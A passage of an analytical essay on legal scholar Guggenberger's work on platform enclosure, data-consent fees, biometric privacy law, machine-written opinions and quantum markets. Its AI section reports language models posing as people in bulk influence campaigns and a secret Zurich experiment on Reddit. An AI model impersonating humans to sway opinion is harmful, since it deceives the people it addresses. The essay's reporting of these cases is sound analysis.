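Usually these functions support one another, because most property has substitutes. A person who cannot use a neighbour's bicycle can find another. But a network's value lies in the people already on it, so an owner who can exclude others controls something that may have no substitute. The economist Harold Demsetz argued that property rights develop when the gains from internalising externalities exceed the costs. Guggenberger takes those costs to be mainly those of drawing and policing boundaries. Online, they are tiny and the gains are enormous, so the theory favours complete enclosure. The owner then captures so much of the network's value that the market concentrates. Businesses must accept a whole ecosystem instead of choosing its parts, and they need a few companies' permission to reach customers.

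Guggenberger identifies five layers of law that enclose a network:

- **Terms of service.** Courts enforce standard terms that almost nobody reads, sometimes against people who merely continued to use a site. According to the FTC, Facebook made developers agree not to compete with its core services.
- **Intellectual property and trade secrets.** These protect the methods a competitor might need in order to connect. Google's parent company received 2,698 US patents in 2024 alone.
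- **Privacy law.** Once users consent, the platform may use their data, while the same law keeps competitors out.
- **Trespass and anti-hacking law.** In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so that breaking a site's rules about the purpose of access is no longer a federal crime. Some state laws still go further.
- **Section 230.** Its immunity for users' posts works much as if a factory could pollute and its neighbours could not sue.

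He argues that the last layer favours large companies, though people usually defend it as a protection for small ones. Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a defamation claim. Immunity from a claim that size would save Meta the full sum, but it would save a start-up worth $50 million at most $50 million. He is right in dollar terms, but Meta would survive the payment and the start-up would not, so the immunity may still matter more to the small company.

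Most economists who write about platforms attribute concentration to network effects themselves. Guggenberger replies that network effects only magnify whatever control the law grants. English, with about 1.5 billion speakers, has enormous network effects, but no company owns it. Email works across providers because its protocol is open.

These examples show that network effects need not produce an owner, but they don't support his claim that law is the main cause of concentration. Terms of service, intellectual property and anti-hacking law also protect newspapers' websites, and newspapers have not merged into one or two. The same laws produce monopolies in some markets and not others, so much of the difference must come from the technology and economics of each market. He concedes part of this, listing data, economies of scale in algorithms and access to capital as independent causes.

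Some of his evidence of lost modularity has a similar weakness. He cites the Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 and the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded flights in 2024. Both show the danger of relying on one supplier. But Amazon Web Services rents out computing and CrowdStrike sells security software, and neither business depends mainly on its customers connecting to each other.

Guggenberger wants courts to refuse to enforce terms that mainly keep competitors out, and lawmakers to require interoperability, as the EU's Digital Markets Act already does for messaging. He would also change the remedy for the legal protections that platforms keep. At present a platform can get an injunction to stop a competitor from collecting its data. If the platform is dominant, he would instead let the competitor continue and pay for proven harm, such as server costs. This is probably his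 most practical proposal, because a court can estimate a server bill far more easily than a fair price for access to a network.

He suggests a compromise on Section 230 in which platforms would keep their immunity from damages, but victims of defamation or harassment could get an injunction against the content. Smaller platforms would be exempt. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta and other companies in cases about harm to users. In a University of Houston Law Center press release, *UH Law Expert Available to Explain Twin Social Media Landmark Jury Verdicts* (2026), Guggenberger said that courts had for the first time held platforms accountable for harmful product design. He predicted that companies would have to rethink "engagement at any cost". A claim about design can avoid Section 230 because it concerns what the company built, not what a user posted.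 He made his prediction before any appeals, but the verdicts suggest that the fifth layer is weaker than it seemed.

Guggenberger also accepts that his remedies have drawbacks. If platforms keep less of the value of their networks, they have less reason to build them, though he thinks open systems make up for this by encouraging others to innovate. Central control can make a network safer and more efficient. Exclusion can even help a newcomer: Snapchat could not have promised disappearing messages if it had been required to pass them to Facebook, which might have kept them. He would therefore require only incumbents to interoperate and let users choose whether to take part. This would protect newcomers, but a regulator would have to decide when a challenger has become an incumbent, which is much the same problem of market definition on which Epic lost.

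## His positions on data consent, AI and quantum computing

Guggenberger's antitrust articles propose changing who may connect to a platform, while *Consent as Friction* (2025) deals with how platforms make money. Companies such as Meta and Google charge advertisers to reach people whose habits they have recorded. Guggenberger proposes consent rules that he thinks could make this practice unprofitable without banning it, although he considers consent a poor protection for privacy.

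### Surveillance by adhesion

A contract of adhesion is one that the weaker party can only accept or reject. Guggenberger coined the term "surveillance by adhesion" for platforms' practice of using such contracts to get permission to collect and analyse personal data. These platforms offer no version of the service without data collection, even for money.

In the EU, this was also a way to comply with the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, allows a company to process personal data only on one of six grounds. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Another is that the company needs the data to perform a contract, as when Amazon uses a customer's address to deliver a parcel. Meta switched from consent to contract in 2018. It put personalised advertising into its terms of service, then argued that it needed users'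 data to deliver what it had promised them.

The case that ended this strategy began when the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, objected to Meta combining data from its different services. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the European Court of Justice held that a contract justifies data processing only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the contract's purpose. Meta could run a social network without personalised advertising, so the contract did not justify processing data for it. Meta's commercial interests did not justify it either, because users could not reasonably expect such use of their data without being asked. The remaining justification was consent, and the court added that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

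Guggenberger points out that it was unusual for the judges to decide for themselves what a social network is for. Courts normally let the parties define what a contract is about, and in practice the company's lawyers do this. Even the EU's 1993 directive on unfair consumer terms exempts a contract's main subject from its fairness test. He expects the judges' reasoning to cover search, shopping, video, music and games as well. An app that gives automated medical advice might be an exception, since advice that ignored a patient's other drugs could be dangerous. But it still could not use the patient's data to choose unrelated advertisements without consent.

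The court did not define an appropriate fee. In November 2023, Meta began offering Europeans a subscription without advertisements for €9.99 a month on the web, and it later offered to cut the price to €5.99. Guggenberger considers five ways to judge such a price:

- **The value of the user's data.** A platform that spied more effectively could then charge more for privacy.
- **Everything the user gives up, including the harm to privacy.** A platform has no claim to be paid for harm it refrains from causing.
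- **The value of the service.** The largest platforms could charge the most, which would push more of their users into consenting.
- **The cost of the service plus a reasonable return**, as for railways or electricity. He finds this hard to square with the purpose of the fee limit, which is to prevent coercion.
- **Whether the fee pressures people into consenting.** This is the test he prefers.

Guggenberger would apply his test by looking at how many people pay. Contentpass, a company that sells access to websites without tracking, reported that 99.9% of users accepted tracking rather than pay €2.99 a month. He would presume that a fee so few people pay is coercive. He wants only a presumption because he accepts that some people freely choose to be tracked. In the introduction to the December 2024 draft, he attributes this uptake test to the court, but the court asked only for an "appropriate"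 fee, as he says later in the same draft.

He argues more convincingly that the fee should be compared with the extra income from personalising advertisements, since a platform can still show unpersonalised ones to a user who refuses consent. By his figures, Facebook earned $75.57 per European user in 2023, while Meta's reduced fee comes to about $77 a year. Meta was therefore asking for roughly all of its advertising income per user, not just the part that depended on personal data.

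### How consent raises a platform's costs

Guggenberger doesn't expect better consent rules to give people control over their data. One study he cites estimated that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year. Consent also doesn't protect third parties. Someone who uploads their DNA to an ancestry database reveals something about their siblings, who were never asked. He still values strict consent rules because they are expensive to follow.

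A platform first has to obtain consent in a form that regulators accept. In 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million, partly because Google had scattered information across several linked documents and put the detailed choices behind a "more options" button. Guggenberger remarks that a regulator could equally have objected to one long document, so regulators might challenge any design. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR and 10% under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

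The consent is then hard to keep and to use. A person may withdraw it at any time and stay on the service, though the platform keeps whatever it has already inferred. The consent also covers only the purposes stated at the start, so a new use of the data needs a new request. Guggenberger's example is Threads, a microblogging service that Meta launched in July 2023 but held back in the EU because of rules on combining data between services. The delay lasted about five months, which hindered Meta but did not keep Threads out of the EU.

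Each refusal also makes the remaining data less valuable, because the platform has fewer people to target and less information for its algorithms to learn from. Suppose a platform earns $40 a year from each user with ordinary advertisements and $50 with personalised ones. If 60% of users consent, personalisation adds an average of $6 per user. If running the consent system and defending it in court costs $3 per user, the platform still gains $3. At 30% consent, personalisation would add only $3, which would just cover that cost, and the algorithms would also be worse at choosing advertisements.

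At that point, Guggenberger expects platforms to return to contextual advertising, which depends on what a person is looking at and needs no profile of them. A post about knitting might carry a coupon for wool. He thinks Google and Amazon could switch more easily than Meta, because people often search just before they buy. He doesn't claim that this would solve every problem. An advertisement for alcohol in a forum about rehabilitation is also contextual, and a service funded by advertising still gains from keeping people on it longer.

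EU enforcement since then has supported half of this prediction. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making users choose between paying and consenting. In December 2025 the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would let EU users choose between fully personalised advertisements and ones that use less personal data. The rules therefore forced Meta to change a product it had defended for years. But the new option still personalises advertisements, though less, and Meta has not gone back to purely contextual advertising.

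### Biometric laws and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general rule that a company needs a justification to use personal data, so Guggenberger takes his American evidence from two state laws on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting them. Anyone affected can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. Texas also requires informed consent, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

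The restaurant chain White Castle scanned its employees' fingerprints, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that every scan counted as a separate violation. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, could then claim $2.5 million for the five years the law allows a claim to cover. White Castle's potential liability exceeded $17 billion. The Illinois legislature changed the law in 2024 so that repeated identical scans count as one violation, which would reduce that employee's claim to $1,000.

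Meta paid $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas over a feature that suggested whom to tag in photographs. Google paid $100 million in Illinois. The Texas case against Google was still pending when Guggenberger wrote his draft, and in May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle it along with other privacy claims. In both states, Google also withheld an app feature that matched selfies with paintings, and it disabled facial recognition on its Nest cameras in Illinois.

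These cases show that a consent rule can stop a product, but they are a weaker guide to advertising. A doorbell camera films strangers who have no practical way to sign a form, while Facebook can ask its users for consent whenever they log in. Much of the rule's effect also came from the size of the damages, and the FTC, which Guggenberger wants to enforce his plan nationally, generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice.

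His plan for the FTC relies on its existing power to act against unfair business practices. The agency must show that a practice is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Guggenberger would have the FTC challenge platforms that offer no less intrusive version of their service, so that they would have to provide one, for a fee if necessary. He also suggests that the FTC treat a company's failure to mention a use of data that people would not expect as deception.

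He chose this route because he expects courts to block anything bolder. The Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a "major question", and in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Requiring an extra option looks more modest than banning personalised advertising, but a judge might not see much difference because Guggenberger openly says the purpose is to end such advertising. He also argues that if the added cost ended the practice, its benefits must have been marginal. That doesn't follow, because a large enough cost can end even a useful practice.

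The plan also needs an agency willing to carry it out. Lina Khan, who called the system of privacy notices outdated when she was FTC chair, left in January 2025, a month before Guggenberger published the final article. State law is another route. California already limits what companies may charge people who use their privacy rights, but the limit covers only the sale or sharing of data and sensitive information.

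### Other answers to the problem of consent

Many privacy scholars agree that people rarely understand what they accept online, but they draw different conclusions. Daniel Solove of George Washington University, whose work Guggenberger cites, calls most privacy consent a fiction. He would let companies keep collecting it but treat it as "murky", something between a yes and a no, so that companies would get only weak permission and would still have duties about how they use the data. Guggenberger would instead make valid consent so demanding that many companies give up on it.

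In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) want to rescue informed consent by requiring evidence that a person actually understood the terms, gathered with the kind of short tests that companies already use in online ethics training. They argue from preliminary experiments that this is feasible and that the cost is not prohibitive. Guggenberger draws on Frischmann's earlier work on deliberate friction, but he gets the result he wants only if such a test is expensive or people abandon it halfway. If it is cheap and most people pass, as Frischmann and Rajtmajer need, platforms will have valid consent and personalised advertising will survive.

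Guggenberger's later paper *The Platform-Property Paradox* raises a further difficulty. In it, he calls privacy laws based on individual control "misguided" because they help large platforms fence off their networks. Stricter consent rules could add to this problem, since a new company would face much of the same cost of building a consent system but have far fewer users to spread it over. Part of his answer is that EU law counts a platform's market power against it when judging whether consent was free, which he compares to a tax on market power. That burden would have to be large to outweigh Meta's advantage of already having the users.

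### Machine-written opinions

Guggenberger published his main piece on AI, *From Fake News to Fake Views*, in January 2023, more than three years after he spoke of turning to the subject and less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it with Peter Salib, his colleague at Houston, for *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security. They predicted that language models would fill social media with opinions from people who do not exist.

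They considered this harder to deal with than false news. A platform can check a false story and label it, but the opinion that Ukraine provoked Russia's invasion is political speech, even if a machine wrote it. Such opinions persuade by seeming common, because people tend to believe what they think others like them believe. In 2016, Russian propagandists could either run crude bots, which repeated themselves and were fairly easy to catch, or pay people to maintain convincing accounts, which was expensive. With a language model, they would no longer have to choose. They could run millions of accounts at almost no cost, each posting recipes and stories about a pet dog for months before mentioning Ukraine.

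The authors didn't expect the models' factual errors to be an obstacle, since people arguing on Twitter also make many. For this purpose, they wrote, "a C- college essay more than does the trick". They also expected trust to decline more widely, as people began to doubt that those who disagreed with them were human.

One of Guggenberger and Salib's proposals was to charge for accounts. Twitter had found more than 50,000 Russian bots from the 2016 election, and at the $8 a month it charged for a blue tick in 2023, that many accounts would cost $400,000 a month. They admitted that this is a trivial sum for a government. They thought requiring a card payment mattered more than the amount, because a bank has to know who holds a credit card. A platform could refuse prepaid cards and Bitcoin and limit the number of accounts per card. They acknowledged that charging would shut out people without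 money or a bank card and harm anonymous speech.

They proposed taxing posts by bots instead. Regulators would audit a random sample of what users see and charge the platform a few cents for each bot post, to reflect the harm it does. If 2% of the sample came from bots, a platform with a billion posts a year would owe $1 million at five cents per bot post. Accounts could stay free and anonymous, and platforms that now profit from bot traffic would have a reason to remove the bots. The authors conceded that the tax would need a large regulatory apparatus and difficult estimates of harm. It would also need auditors who can recognise a bot, though examining a small sample closely is far easier than screening every post.

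The technical part of the forecast has held up well. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and users credited them over a hundred times with changing their view. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

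There is less evidence that such accounts have crowded out human debate. In June 2025 OpenAI described several covert campaigns that had used its models to write comments in bulk. In one, probably from China, accounts replied to their own posts to imitate a discussion. Most of the campaigns reached few real people, but this is only mildly reassuring because those that get caught are likely to be the clumsier ones. In January 2026, researchers writing in *Science* still described coordinated swarms of AI accounts mainly as a future threat.

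Paid accounts have been a disappointing test of whether users are human. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy a blue tick without X properly checking their identity. This is evidence against the policy the essay cautiously praised, but not against the stricter checks it proposed adding.

His later remarks on AI are brief and concern market power. In *The Platform-Property Paradox*, Guggenberger lists large language models with social media, app stores and advertising among the "critical chokepoints" that a handful of platforms control. The court rulings and studies he cites there deal with the older markets, and several predate ChatGPT. His theory also fits language models less well than social networks, because a chatbot doesn't connect its users to one another. Several companies offer comparable models, and anyone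 can download some of the good ones. A stronger argument that the market is concentrated would start with the cost of computing power.

### Markets for quantum technology

Quantum computers use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot. In 2025 Guggenberger and Tracey Forrest of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *Structuring Markets for Strategic Quantum Innovation* in Just Security. The article applies his worries about platforms to a market that is only starting to form. Google, IBM and Microsoft are among the largest companies in that market, and the founders of big technology companies have invested in smaller ones such as D-Wave and Quantinuum. About 80% of investment is private.

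Guggenberger and Forrest want governments to fund more of the basic research, since companies tend to keep their results secret and favour work that will soon make money. They also want to stop today's technology giants from taking over the new market. Stricter merger control would make it harder to buy young competitors, which would have more reason to go public. Antitrust authorities would act against companies that abuse control of a technical bottleneck. Governments would also buy early products from small and medium-sized firms, giving them a first customer and a chance to test their products.

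They prefer rules for particular uses over rules for the technology as a whole. A single set of rules would suit neither secure quantum communication, which might help criminals hide, nor a powerful quantum computer, which might help someone break codes. They also argue that limits on copyright enforcement allowed search engines, and later language models, to learn from vast amounts of data and grow quickly.

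He and Forrest want to prevent a monopoly in quantum technology from forming, whereas *Essential Platforms* would let an established platform enjoy its monopoly for a while before making it share its network. Prevention takes less effort if it works, but it means acting before anyone knows which products will matter. The Just Security article concedes that many of the expected applications may never appear.

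*Schrödinger's Quantum Market*, the International Center for Law & Economics' reply to an inquiry that Italy's competition authority opened in March 2026, makes that uncertainty its main objection. Competition authorities judge a company's conduct by prices, terms of access and other signals from a working market. The paper argues that quantum computing has too few of these signals for a reliable analysis, so early intervention could hold the technology back.

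The objection is strong against merger control. An authority trying to block the purchase of a quantum start-up would have to predict competition between products that neither company sells yet, and Guggenberger and Forrest give no test for doing so. The objection has little force against public research funding or government purchases from small firms, because neither requires defining a market.
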